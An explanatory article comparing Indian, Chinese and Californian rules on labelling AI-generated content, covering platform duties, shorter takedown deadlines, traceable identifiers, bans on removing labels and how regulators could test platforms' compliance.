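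Social media services with at least 5 million registered users in India must ask people whether an upload is synthetic before publishing it. They must also use technical means to check the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic. This goes further than California's rule because platforms can't rely on metadata alone. When a file has lost its marks and the user lies, platforms have to depend on detectors, which can make mistakes.

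A service that breaks the rules can lose its immunity from liability for what its users post. That is a serious threat to a social network, which hosts millions of posts it hasn't read. It may matter less to a company that only generates images, because it is debatable whether the immunity ever protected content its own model produced.

The rules also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a court or government order from 36 hours to 3. Such a short deadline gives platforms a strong incentive to remove content before investigating it, which could harm satire and accurate reporting. This risk comes from the removal deadline, which India could have left out while still requiring labels.

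India, China and California all require an identifier for each AI-generated item, so a provider that keeps account records could trace a picture to the person who made it, whether a fraudster or a satirist. California limits the personal information that public checking tools can reveal, but a provider could still match the identifier to its own records.

### Whether a ban on removal can work

China has the broadest ban on tampering with labels on AI-generated content. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools or services to help others do so. In India, the service that generated the content may not let users remove or suppress the label or metadata. California's ban applies to platforms.

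A ban on individuals removing labels is hard to enforce because successful removal destroys the evidence. An investigator who finds an unlabeled picture has to show that it once had a label, which may require the AI provider's logs. In China, the investigator must also show malice, since people can innocently remove metadata just by taking a screenshot. The ban is more useful after police have caught a scammer for another reason, because the deleted labels can then support the case.

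People who sell removal tools are easier to find because they advertise, but they may be in another country, like the Paris entrepreneur behind the popular tool aimed at Claude's watermark. China could block foreign sellers' sites or take action against domestic sellers, but it can't realistically ban cropping, screenshots or asking another chatbot to rewrite a paragraph. A ban on dedicated tools would still do some good, mostly by hindering casual users who can't find another method.

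Platforms are the most practical target for enforcement because there are few of them and a regulator can post marked files, download them and check which marks remain, much as The Washington Post did with eight platforms. Suppose a platform says it preserves 99% of records, and an inspector finds that 5 of 100 test files have lost theirs. If the platform's figure were right, five or more files would lose their records in only about one in 300 such tests. The inspector could show that the system was failing without proving anyone's intent. Under California's law, the platform could still argue that it hadn't stripped the records knowingly, but this would be much harder after a regulator had sent it the results.

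Even if platforms complied perfectly, some AI-generated images would go unlabeled. If generators attach records to 90% of their images and 80% of those records survive until upload, a platform that shows every record it receives will label only 72% of the images. To label most of the rest, platforms would also have to check for watermarks, which California's rule doesn't clearly require.
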